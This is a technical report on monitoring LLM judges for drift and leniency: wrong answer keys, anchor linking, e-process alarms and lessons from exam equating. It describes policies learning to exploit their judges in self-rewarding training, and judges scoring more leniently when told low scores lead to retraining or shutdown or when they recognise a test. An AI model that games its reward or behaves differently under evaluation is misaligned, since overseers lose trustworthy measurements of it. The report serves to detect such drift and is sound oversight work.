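Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in about 21,000 multiple-choice items by comparing the answers of 114 models. Stronger models normally choose the keyed answer more often than weaker ones, but they tend to choose it less often when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted both patterns to each item and ranked the items by how much better the second one fitted. GPT-5.4, drawing on verdicts from several strong models, judged that 95% of the top 200 had wrong keys, leaving ambiguous items aside. The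 figure therefore measures agreement with other models, not with human experts. Many of the errors came from automatic labelling rules or from uncorrected mistakes in older benchmarks.

Wrong answer keys distort a judge's measured false-acceptance rate more as the policy improves. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tasks have wrong keys, that no wrong answer matches a wrong key, and that the judge consistently passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. When the policy solves half of the tasks, the measured rate is 31%, close to the true 30%. When the policy solves 95%, the keys mark 69 answers as wrong, but 19 of these are right, and the measured rate is 48%. The judge seems to have become more lenient although it has not changed. Before concluding that a judge has drifted, a developer should therefore read a sample of the "wrong" answers that it passed.

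A model can memorise a question and its answer key from its training data. A judge that knows the keys will grade old anchors more accurately than new tasks of the same kind, so the old anchors will hide its leniency on other tasks. Comparing its error rates on the old anchors and the new tasks should reveal the memorisation.

Wrong keys can also help expose memorisation, because a model that works out the answer should disagree with them. Land and Bikel's data included six reward models, which developers train to score answers. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark, but the responses alone aren't enough to tell which. A developer could keep a few items with known wrong keys in the anchor set to detect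 either problem.

Reference items that have become too easy do not raise false alarms, but they leave few wrong answers for measuring false acceptance. If there are only 20 wrong answers and the judge passes 30% of them, the 95% margin of error on the false acceptance rate is about 20 percentage points. Land and Bikel dropped 8% of their items before fitting their model because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a simple filter that keeps an item if at least one model in a reference panel scores between 0.20 and 0.80 on it. The panel has to be updated as the policy improves, or the filter will keep items that the policy now always solves.

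A judge may recognise some reference items as tests. Language models can often tell when they are being tested, according to a research summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). But recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and in one of the studies it covers, reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as before. These findings concern models that answer questions, and direct evidence seems to be lacking on whether judges grade differently when they recognise an anchor.

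The nearest evidence comes from *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether telling a judge the consequences of its verdicts changes them. Three judges decided whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. In some conditions, an added sentence told the judge that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained or shut down, or that high scores would lead to its deployment. The largest effect was on borderline harmful responses, of which DeepSeek-R1-32B flagged 23.3% under the deployment wording, down from 33.1%. A keyword search of that judge's reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

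The overall pattern is weaker than this example suggests. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons were lenient, but that count includes comparisons with no change. Still, one sentence of context can evidently shift a judge's verdicts, and reading its reasoning may not reveal why. If a judge grades anchors more carefully when it recognizes them, the anchors will understate its leniency on ordinary work.

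A developer can test for this by having the judge grade the same stored answers under routine wording and under wording that sounds like a test. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) uses a similar design for scientific claims, starting with a routine request to evaluate a result and ending with a request for a line-by-line audit. Both requests are in the same conversation, so the earlier discussion may affect the audit. Using separate conversations lets the developer attribute a difference to the wording. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* instead rewrites test prompts to resemble real use while keeping their meaning.

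### The size of DIF in AI benchmarks

The available measurements compare languages and model families rather than successive versions of one judge, but the differences are large enough to suggest caution. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages. For each translation, they used the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages to link the difficulty scale to the English one, then tested whether the remaining problems differed in difficulty. On average, 48.3% differed significantly from the English version, ranging from 34% to 63% depending on the language. The mean shift was 1.14 logits, almost as large as the fifth anchor's in the example. For translated questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge,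 the average share that differed significantly was 31.8%.

Swahili and Telugu had the highest rate of unstable problems on MGSM, at 63% of the tested problems, or about 47% of all problems. More than half of all problems would therefore be stable, but only if every problem in the untested anchor quarter is stable. Dhar and colleagues chose that quarter from the same data, so the reasoning is still circular. A developer who translates an anchor should treat the translation as a new item with an unknown difficulty.

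DIF between model families matters most when models' scores are close. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used three rounds of purification to find the half of each benchmark's items with the least DIF between families such as Llama and Qwen. Scoring models on only those items changed the overall rankings little. But in four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the cross-family pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% for random subsets of the same size and similar composition. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the results did not differ from those for random subsets. By analogy, a one-point change in a judge's measured leniency could depend on which anchors the developer chose, especially if the new judge comes from another model family.

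### Replacing an anchor without breaking the scale

After setting aside the fifth anchor in the example, the developer needs another hard anchor. Suppose the later judge's gradings give a candidate a difficulty of 0.40. The four stable anchors show that difficulties on the later scale are 0.30 lower than on the original one, so the candidate's original-scale difficulty is 0.70. If the developer had left the drifted anchor in the link, the result would have been 0.88. That error of 0.18 would affect every later comparison that used the new anchor.

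*Fixed-parameter calibration* does the same job for larger sets. It holds the parameters of the old anchors at their recorded values and estimates only those of the new items. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, applied it to benchmark collections that grow over time:

1. They fit a model of ability and difficulty to many reference models' answers on the first benchmark.
2. They group questions with similar parameters and keep the most typical question from each group as an anchor.
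3. When a new benchmark arrives, they estimate its parameters with all the earlier anchors fixed, and choose anchors from it too.
4. A new model then answers only the anchors, and the fitted model predicts its accuracy on everything else.

With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. The error stayed stable as Habba and colleagues added more benchmarks. Re-estimating every parameter at each step was no more accurate, took more computation and meant that old ability estimates could not be compared with new ones. Choosing only the most discriminating questions as anchors gave clearly larger errors, because those questions covered a narrow part of the range.

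These experiments simulated the arrival of new benchmarks by adding existing ones in random order. They did not test the effect of an old anchor leaking as new benchmarks are added. Holding an anchor's difficulty at an outdated value would pass the error on to the new items, so developers have to screen anchors before calibration. Screening can also flag anchors that haven't changed. In the simulations of *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration*, no item drifted, yet the share of items flagged rose with the number of test-takers. A developer who grades anchors very often will gradually discard good ones unless a change has to reach a minimum size before an anchor is flagged.

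The method also needs a lot of data. On one of their two collections, Habba and colleagues needed about 100 reference models for reliable results, and few developers have that many judges. Complicated models can fail on small sets. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted models with two dimensions of ability to 15 small benchmarks, and for 14 of them the repeated estimation runs did not settle on the same values. With few judges, it is better to estimate a single difficulty per anchor and repeat the gradings many times. This may lose little accuracy, since *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* found only marginal differences between fixed-parameter calibration and mean linking in human testing.

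A developer who has kept the original judge can also check the replacement anchor directly by having that judge grade it repeatedly. In the example, these gradings should give a difficulty of about 0.70. If the value is clearly different, either the link is wrong or the two judges treat that answer differently, and the developer should choose another anchor.

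## Monitoring during training and deciding what changed

The comparisons so far involve two versions of a judge. A training run can produce hundreds of versions, and developers who check each one for drift need a test that stays reliable no matter how often they run it.

### Why an ordinary test fails

When nothing has changed, a single planned test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints, each on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

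Pooling the data as they arrive reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a calculation showing that, in clinical trials, ten looks at accumulating data raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%. A stricter threshold of 1.07% brought the rate back to 5%, but only for ten looks planned in advance. Ramdas and Wang explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024) that a false alarm typically becomes certain when there is no limit on the number of looks.

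Yitao Li used simulated streams of re-graded anchors to measure how repeated testing affects false alarms. One method tested a rolling window of recent grades at the 5% significance level after every new grade. It gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where the judge never changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. In runs with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

### Betting against "no change"

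An *e-process* allows continuous checking. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea through a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large fortune is evidence against the hypothesis.

Suppose the original judge passes 30% of a set of stored wrong answers. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly draws a stored answer at random for the current judge to grade. Before each grading, the developer bets that the judge now passes more than 30%. With $X = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a fail, each grading multiplies the developer's wealth by

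$$1 + \lambda (X - 0.3),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 1$, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.7 and a fail by 0.7. If the judge still passes 30%, the average multiplier is $0.3 \times 1.7 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 1$, so the bet gains nothing on average. If the judge now passes 50%, the wealth typically grows by about 9% per grading and reaches 20 after about 34 gradings.

The developer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Imagine many runs in which the judge hasn't changed and the developer stops betting at that point. The average wealth across the runs is still at most 1, and every run that reached 20 contributes at least 20 to it, so no more than one run in twenty can have got there. The general result is *Ville's inequality*. For wealth $W_n$ after $n$ bets,

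$$P(W_n \geq 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \leq \alpha.$$

The bound holds for every $n$ at once, so the developer can check the results after each grade, stop at any time, or add more gradings because the results look suspicious. The developer can also change the size of the bet, as long as they set it before seeing the next grade.

Sequential testing does not always need more data than a fixed-sample test. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, a fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. A sequential test needs 139 on average when the coin is biased, partly because it can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

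Two refinements suit long training runs. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold $1/\alpha$ is stricter than necessary for a run of fixed length. A developer who commits to a length in advance can use a lower threshold, but may lose the false-alarm guarantee by monitoring for longer. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) combine e-processes that start at different times, so that a long uneventful period doesn't delay the detection of a late change. Their method limits how often false alarms occur, rather than the probability of ever having one.

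### Two alarms and a guard window

Li's monitor for commercial AI products uses e-processes. Scores can fall because the product got worse or because the judge changed, so the monitor has two alarms.

The system alarm monitors the quality of the system's answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger judge scores a sample of them (30% in the main set-up). For each combination of scoring criterion and topic, an e-process tests whether the stronger judge's average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level.

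The judge alarm uses frozen anchors with human scores. After every fifth product answer, the current strong judge re-grades one anchor drawn at random. If the judge gives it a score $y$ and the human score is $h$, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}.$$

The e-process is a running bet that the average of $g$ has moved away from its value under the original judge. Each of the $R$ criteria has two bets, one on leniency and one on severity, so an alarm threshold of $2R/\alpha$ for each bet keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below $\alpha$.

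The baseline includes any leniency the judge had at the start, so the alarm indicates a change from that baseline rather than leniency itself. The human scores also cancel out, so the average of $g$ moves by half the change in the judge's average score, and the human scores only help reduce noise.

A change in the product can't affect the stored answers, but a change in the judge can set off both alarms. After a system alarm, Li's rule therefore allows a *guard window* of $W$ more product answers. It attributes the system alarm to the judge if the judge alarm has sounded by the end of the window, and to the product otherwise.

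Li tested the scheme on 1,498 chatbot answers judged on five criteria and 1,498 summaries judged on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 answers, with any change starting at position 300, and each alarm had $\alpha = 0.1$. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and gave slightly higher scores on most criteria, by at most about 0.07.

| Anchors | Re-grading rate | Re-gradings after the change | Runs detected, chatbot answers | Runs detected, summaries |
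|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 per 20 answers | 45 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 1 per 8 answers | 112 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 1 per 5 answers | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With only 45 re-gradings after the change, a shift this small would have been hard to detect with any set. In the best configuration for chatbot answers, the median delay was 498 product answers, or about 100 re-gradings. (Elsewhere Li gives the detection rate as 97%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.)

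When nothing changed, the judge alarm sounded in 2 of 60 runs, below the permitted 10%. Li tuned a classical detector, Page–Hinkley, on 60 unchanged streams. On chatbot answers, it had a false-alarm rate of 8% but caught the version change in only 8% of runs. Li's main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade every answer, and the anchors made up less than a third of the configuration's cost.

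The rule never attributed the effect of the version change to the product. This is a weak test, because a more generous judge can't trigger an alarm that responds only to falling scores. The effect of the stricter grading prompt described earlier was harder to attribute, because the prompt lowered scores and could set off both alarms.

| Guard window $W$, in product answers | Judge changes blamed on the product, chatbot answers | Judge changes blamed on the product, summaries |
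|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The prompt lowered scores more for summaries than for chatbot answers, so the judge alarm sounded sooner, after 205 answers rather than 370. Li describes this as a race that the anchors have to win. With an artificial shift of 0.25 but only 50 anchors at one in twenty, the system alarm usually came first, and the rule attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the product. A wider window didn't increase false verdicts against the judge, but it makes the developer wait longer to act on a real fault in the product.

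In half of the 120 runs, the product got worse at the same time as the judge changed. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs, because scores from a changed judge can't show what happened to the product. The developer can therefore miss a real regression until they have linked the new judge to the old scale.

The simulations also have a cleaner baseline than a real run would. They replay stored scores, so an unchanged judge repeats its grades exactly, whereas a real judge's grades vary between passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that one older Mistral judge agreed so poorly with its own second pass (a rank correlation of 0.34) that much of the apparent difference between versions was noise. A baseline from a single noisy pass will be slightly wrong, and an e-process that runs long enough can flag that error as drift.

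### How many re-gradings are enough

Let $\delta$ be the shift in the average gap and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gaps. With the best bet size, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about $\delta^2 / 2\sigma^2$ per re-grading when the shift is small. The number of re-gradings needed to reach a threshold $b$ is then roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln b}{\delta^2}.$$

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that when false alarms must be rare, the shortest possible delay in detecting a change has the general form of the logarithm of the required average time between false alarms, divided by the information in each observation.

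For five criteria and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is $2 \times 5 / 0.1 = 100$, and its logarithm is 4.6. A leniency shift of 0.07 moves the rescaled gap by 0.035. If the original gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is an assumption, the rescaled ones have 0.125, and

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.125^2 \times 4.6}{0.035^2} \approx 117.$$

This is close to the roughly 100 re-gradings that Li's system typically needed. The rescaling halves both the shift and the spread, so their ratio is unchanged. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of catching the change needs more re-gradings. By the same approximation, the alarm would have gone off in about 60% of runs after 117 re-gradings, and in 90% after about 220.

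Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many re-gradings. Lowering the false-alarm limit $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number by only half.

The formula underestimates how many re-gradings it takes to detect a large shift. The stricter prompt lowered scores on one criterion by 0.15 for chatbot answers. The formula gives about 26 re-gradings for a shift of that size, but Li's system took about 74. One reason is that the wealth cannot become negative, which limits the size of each bet. Another is that Li's method sets each bet using all earlier grades, including those from before the change, so the bets are small at first.

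Reducing the spread helps more than adding anchors. Comparing a judge's new score with its own earlier score for the same essay removes the differences between essays. With this paired comparison, Sunkavalli needed only 20 essays to detect four of the five version changes described earlier, each with a probability of at least 86%. One was a shift of 45 points on the 1,000-point scale. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. A developer who repeats the comparison at every checkpoint would need more essays, because these figures don't allow for repeated testing.

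A change confined to one topic is easy to miss. Suppose a judge becomes lenient on one of six equally common topics. If the topics are pooled, the average shift is one-sixth as large, so detecting it takes 36 times as many re-gradings as detecting the same shift on every topic. Separate bets for each topic take about 8 times as many, because they split the re-gradings six ways and raise the threshold from 100 to 600. Li pooled the anchors, reasoning that a judge probably changes everywhere at once. But separate bets look safer in self-rewarding training, where the policy may concentrate on one kind of task.

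### Adapting the scheme to self-generated reward

When the judge shares its weights with the policy, it changes at every update. The hypothesis "no change" is then false from the first step, and an alarm that rejects it is correct but useless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this by testing whether the error has risen by more than a set tolerance. For a judge whose false-acceptance rate was originally $F_0$, the multiplier becomes

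$$1 + \lambda (X - F_0 - \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the rise that the developer is willing to accept. Tolerance makes detection slower. In the earlier example, a tolerance of 0.02 leaves only 0.05 of the 0.07 shift to detect and raises the estimate from about 117 re-gradings to 230.

Answer keys replace human scores. They split both the frozen and the fresh anchors into right and wrong answers, and each of the four resulting groups has its own stream. The developer bets that the judge passes more of the wrong answers, or fewer of the right ones, than it did originally. Li's system alarm looks for falling scores, but here the emphasis is on rising scores, which are the suspicious case in self-rewarding training.

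The fresh tasks should come from a fixed pool in random order. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed judge's agreement with people can fall because the cases it evaluates have changed. If the tasks became harder during training, they could trigger an alarm even if neither the policy nor the judge had drifted.

With four streams, one bet in each and $\alpha = 0.1$ overall, the threshold is 40. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, an e-process would need about 36 wrong answers to detect a jump in false acceptance from 65% to 89%, like the one in Zhou's self-play experiment. A policy that gets 20% of its answers right produces 36 wrong answers in 45 tasks, but a policy that gets 95% right needs 720 tasks.

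The tolerance also has to cover error in the baseline. With 500 wrong answers and a true rate of 65%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a tolerance of 1 point could cause false alarms.

Nobody seems to have tested this adaptation directly. Li's judges changed once and abruptly, whereas a self-rewarding judge may change slightly at every update. A betting method that learns from past grades could react slowly to such gradual drift. There is also no evidence yet on how large the tolerance on the reward can be before training suffers.

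The guard window also needs rethinking. Li's product and judge were separate systems, so asking which one had changed made sense. When they share weights, both normally change together. Li's rule returns "judge" whenever both alarms go off within the window, so it could miss exploitation that happens alongside a change in the judge.

### Reading the pattern of alarms

The alarms on wrong answers are the most informative for leniency.

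| Frozen wrong answers | Fresh wrong answers | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No large rise in leniency, or too little data | Did accuracy rise along with the score? |
| Alarm | Alarm | More lenient judge, possibly exploited too | Have the original judge grade the fresh answers |
| No alarm | Alarm | Exploited judge, or subtler mistakes by a more able policy | Compare the change in accuracy |
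| Alarm | No alarm | Judge more lenient only on older kinds of answer, or too few fresh mistakes | Count the wrong fresh answers |

When both alarms go off, a stored copy of the original judge can show how much each cause contributed. Suppose the original judge passed 30% of the policy's wrong answers at the start, and the current judge passes 60% of the policy's current wrong answers. If the original judge passes 45% of those same answers, the change in the policy's answers accounts for 15 percentage points of the rise, and the change in the judge accounts for the other 15.

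When only the fresh alarm has sounded, the alarm on the frozen stream may just be slower. Li's solution is to wait, but in training the policy would keep learning from a doubtful reward in the meantime. The developer can instead pause the run and collect many more re-gradings of the frozen anchors at once. Ramdas and colleagues note that e-processes remain valid when someone continues collecting data for any reason. The extra anchors should still be drawn at random, and the developer should still set each bet before seeing the grade.

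Re-grading more frozen anchors, or re-grading them more often, will not reveal exploitation of an unchanged judge. With Zhou's 14-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers that the original judge passed rose from 60% to 89% after self-play. The absence of an alarm from frozen anchors is therefore no reason to trust the reward.

A new alarm alone does not prove exploitation either, since a more capable policy's mistakes can be harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and tended to carry early mistakes through consistently, which made their wrong solutions look sound.

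The change in accuracy helps to tell whether the policy has become more capable or has learned to exploit the judge. In the self-play experiments, accuracy stayed flat while false acceptance rose, so greater ability is an unlikely explanation. If both rise, the developer could train a second policy on the answer key until it reaches the same accuracy, then have the original judge grade its wrong answers. If the judge passes as many of these as it did of the first policy's, greater ability is enough to explain the rise in false acceptance. If it passes clearly fewer, the first policy has probably learned to exploit the judge, at least on tasks with a key.

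## Evidence from examinations on whether checkable items reveal changed marking

The alarms described so far concern tasks with an answer key, but a developer who trains a policy on essays also needs to know whether the grading of essays has changed. Exam boards have a similar problem. Many exams combine machine-scored multiple-choice questions with essays or short written answers, which people mark. Boards would like to link one year's paper to the next through repeated multiple-choice questions alone, because candidates remember essay questions and markers' standards shift. Researchers have been measuring how much error this method of linking causes for more than two decades.

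### What a multiple-choice anchor assumes

Suppose a board sets the same essay question two years running, and the average mark rises from 12 to 14 out of 20. This year's candidates may write better, or this year's markers may be more generous. If the board uses the essay question as an anchor, it assumes that the question is as hard as before and concludes that the candidates are more able, even if the markers were just more generous. That mistake also affects the rest of the paper. The board expects a more able group to do better on the new questions too, so if the candidates didn't, it decides that those questions were harder and adjusts everyone's score upwards.

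Tate (1999) argued in *A cautionary note on IRT-based linking of tests with polytomous items* that the usual way of linking multiple-choice tests needs changing when people mark the answers, because markers may vary from year to year in their severity and in how well they tell good answers from bad ones.

No marker scores the multiple-choice questions, so a change in marking can't affect them. If this year's candidates do no better on the repeated multiple-choice questions, the board can attribute the two extra essay marks to easier marking. *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) states the assumption behind this inference, which is that the groups differ just as much in written skills as in multiple-choice skills. If this year's candidates write better but are no better at multiple choice, the board will mistake their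 improvement for leniency and remove the extra marks.

According to Walker and Kim (2010), in *Examining Two Strategies to Link Mixed-Format Tests Using Multiple-Choice Anchors*, a multiple-choice anchor can work if both parts of the test measure the same thing, or if the relationship between the multiple-choice part and the whole test is the same in both groups of test takers. A developer can't assume the second condition holds, because training on essays may improve a policy's writing without improving its mathematics.

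### Simulated candidates

In a simulation, researchers know the candidates' true skills, so they can measure the error in the linked scores. In Tate's 2000 simulation, written skill and multiple-choice skill correlated at 0.6. Sykes, Hou and colleagues (2002), in *Multidimensionality and the Equating of a Mixed-Format Math Examination*, report that anchors with only multiple-choice questions failed to capture a large rise in average written skill.

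Lee, He and colleagues varied the conditions more systematically in a chapter of Kolen and Lee's *Mixed-Format Tests* (2012). They based their simulated exam on the Advanced Placement exam in world history, which American secondary-school students take for college credit. It had 70 multiple-choice questions and three written answers. The total score ran from 0 to 124, and 22 multiple-choice questions served as the anchor. This year's group was better than last year's by the same amount in both skills. A link was acceptable if its bias stayed below half a point. With the better of the two families of linking methods, the skills had to correlate at least this strongly:

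| Difference between the groups, in standard deviations | Minimum correlation between the two skills |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 (the lowest value tested) |
| 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | no correlation was high enough |

The 0.7 requirement therefore applies only to nearly equal groups. Liao and colleagues report that Wang's 2013 thesis put the minimum as low as 0.5 under similar conditions. The two results may be closer than they look, because the average bias in the history simulation was also acceptable at 0.5. Lee's team recommended 0.7 to be safe because the bias at some high scores was not acceptable at 0.5.

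Half a point is a strict standard. It is only 0.02 standard deviations, since the chapter's conversion table implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points. Even when the groups differed by 0.5 standard deviations and the skills correlated at only 0.5, the typical bias was about 1.9 points, or 0.09 standard deviations. That could lower a candidate's grade, but it would hardly matter to a developer trying to explain a rise of half a standard deviation.

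However, two features of the simulation favoured the anchor. Multiple-choice questions made up 56% of the marks, so the anchor had to stand in for written skill in less than half of the test. Both skills also always improved equally, so the assumption in question was true by design.

Pak and Lee dropped the assumption of equal improvement in a chapter of Kolen and Lee's *Mixed-Format Tests* (2014), the next volume in the series. They used a Spanish literature exam with 65 multiple-choice questions and seven written answers, and tried 486 combinations of conditions. The error was largest when the two groups were equal at multiple choice but the new group was 0.3 standard deviations better at written answers. Scores on a multiple-choice anchor don't show whether such a group writes better or had easier written questions.

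Pak and Lee also let the correlation between the two skills differ between the years. On the raw score scale, almost no method then kept the bias below half a point, and neither more candidates nor a longer anchor seemed to help. When they converted the scores to five broad grades, every method passed, but a scale that coarse hides most errors. Similarly, if a policy learns during training to write essays that its judge scores highly, the link between its essay scores and its accuracy may weaken, and adding more checkable tasks would not restore that link.

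### Real candidates

Studies of real exams generally favour re-marking old essays over relying on multiple choice. *Equating of Mixed-Format Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008) compared four ways of linking scores. Bias was much larger with a multiple-choice anchor, or a mixed anchor whose written answers nobody had re-marked, than with a re-marked anchor or a design that needed no anchor.

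The same team published another comparison in 2010, on a test where multiple choice supplied only a third of the marks. Liao and colleagues report that the multiple-choice anchor was off by about 1.5 points, roughly three times the error of an anchor with re-marked answers. Walker and Kim also studied a test that was one-third multiple choice. The anchor's correlation with the total score was only about 0.55, and the bias was again very large.

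Liao and colleagues examined whether a multiple-choice anchor works better when the written part is small. They used data from a licensing exam for new educators, with 80 multiple-choice questions worth 70% of the marks and seven written answers worth 30%. Scores on the two parts correlated at about 0.70 after correction for measurement error.

The testing programme had used two versions of the exam, Form A and Form B, twice each without changing any questions. For each form, Liao and colleagues took the answers of more than 500 candidates from the first occasion, chosen at random. Markers from the second occasion re-marked these answers, which were mixed in with the new ones. Subtracting the average multiple-choice score from the average total shows what happened to the written marks:

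| Average written mark | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| First group, original markers | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| First group, later markers | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Second group, later markers | 21.6 | 23.6 |

On Form A, the second group scored 1.0 points lower than the first. When the later markers re-marked the first group's answers, they gave them 0.9 points less than the original markers had, so nearly all of the decline came from stricter marking. On Form B, scores rose by 1.1 points, and more lenient marking accounted for 0.8 of that. Without the re-marking, both changes could have looked like changes in ability.

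The multiple-choice averages moved much less, falling by 0.4 points on Form A and rising by 0.6 on Form B, which would have given the board a hint that marking had changed. To see how good a hint, Liao and colleagues measured how far each method's linked scores were from those based on re-marking:

| Method | Form A, all candidates | Form B, all candidates | Form A, middle 80% | Form B, middle 80% |
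|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice anchor, re-marked sample | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Multiple-choice anchor, whole first group | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All questions, assuming unchanged marking | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

For candidates in the middle of the range, the multiple-choice anchor was clearly better than assuming that marking had not changed. Across all candidates, its error was still more than half a point, which the testing programme considers large. Liao and colleagues conclude that the differences between groups in one kind of skill did not exactly match the differences in the other.

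This case was unusually favourable to multiple choice. The anchor made up 70% of the test, whereas repeated multiple-choice questions normally make up no more than 35% of this exam. The groups were also very similar, differing by about 0.1 standard deviations or less on multiple choice. A policy can change much more than that during training, and its essay score has no multiple-choice part.

At the most common pass mark, the multiple-choice anchor led to the same decision as re-marking for every candidate. But Liao and colleagues warn that a series of small shifts in the same direction could substantially change the standard for passing. A developer who links each checkpoint only to the previous one runs the same risk, so linking every checkpoint directly to the original judge is safer.

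An item's format also does not reliably indicate which skill it measures. Sykes and colleagues studied a mathematics test for American fifth-graders (aged about ten or eleven) that measured two distinct skills, which correlated at 0.58. Almost all the written questions depended mainly on the first skill, but so did some multiple-choice questions. The researchers built four anchor sets of 12 questions each, all similar in content and difficulty. Two sets drew equally on both skills, and the other two drew more on one skill than the other.

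With one balanced anchor set as the standard, results from the other balanced set typically differed by 2.7 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 50. The difference was 6.5 points for the set that leaned towards the first skill and 3.4 for the set that leaned towards the second. Because the standard was also an anchor set, these differences don't measure error against the true values. A developer could still apply the idea by choosing verifiable tasks on which models' results correlate with human grades of their essays, rather than the tasks that are easiest to check.

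### Estimating leniency from two gains

Suppose that a policy's average self-assigned essay score rises by 0.6 standard deviations during training, while its verified accuracy on other tasks rises by 0.2. (If ability follows a normal curve, going from 50% to 58% right is a rise of about 0.2.) Let $\Delta S$ be the rise in the essay score and $\Delta Q_v$ the gain on verifiable tasks. Let $b$ be the gain in essay quality that normally goes with a gain of one standard deviation on verifiable tasks, $u$ any further gain in essay quality, and $\Delta L$ the change in leniency towards the policy's essays. Then

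$$\Delta S = b\,\Delta Q_v + u + \Delta L.$$

With both skills in standard deviations, the slope $b$ for predicting one from the other equals their correlation. A correlation of 0.7, as in the licensing exam, gives an expected gain of $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$, so

$$u + \Delta L = 0.6 - 0.14 = 0.46.$$

The other 0.46 is leniency, a real gain confined to essays, or a mix of the two. The exact slope makes little difference, since a slope of 0.5 would leave 0.50 unexplained and a slope of 1 would leave 0.40. The slope would have to be 3 for the gain on verifiable tasks to explain the whole rise.

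The calculation shows that something other than general improvement contributed, but not how much of the 0.46 comes from leniency and how much from a gain in writing alone. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance in essay skill unrelated to the checkable skill, since $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. A large gain in writing alone is therefore quite possible, especially if the policy's reward comes only from essays. If the developer subtracted all 0.46 as leniency, a policy that had learned to write better would get no credit for it.

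The slope is also uncertain, because a correlation across candidates or models at one moment does not measure how much one model's essays improve when training raises its accuracy. A developer could estimate this improvement from earlier training runs in which people graded essays from several checkpoints.

As with the alarms, the developer can use a stored copy of the original judge to explain part of the remainder. If it grades the policy's current essays 0.30 standard deviations lower than the current judge does, 0.30 of the 0.46 comes from the change in the judge. The other 0.16 comes from either better writing or essays that exploit weaknesses the original judge already had. To tell these apart, the developer needs people to grade a mixture of early and late essays without knowing which is which.

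### Keyed questions, re-marked essays and seeded scripts

Exam boards have three ways of checking whether marking has changed, and each corresponds to a different check on an AI judge.

| Exam practice | What it measures | Closest check on an AI judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions that no marker sees | Change in the candidates' checkable skill | The policy's verified accuracy | A gain or loss confined to essays |
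| Old essays that new markers mark again | Change in the marking standard | Stored essays that both judge versions grade | Leniency that both versions share, and new ways of exploiting the judge |
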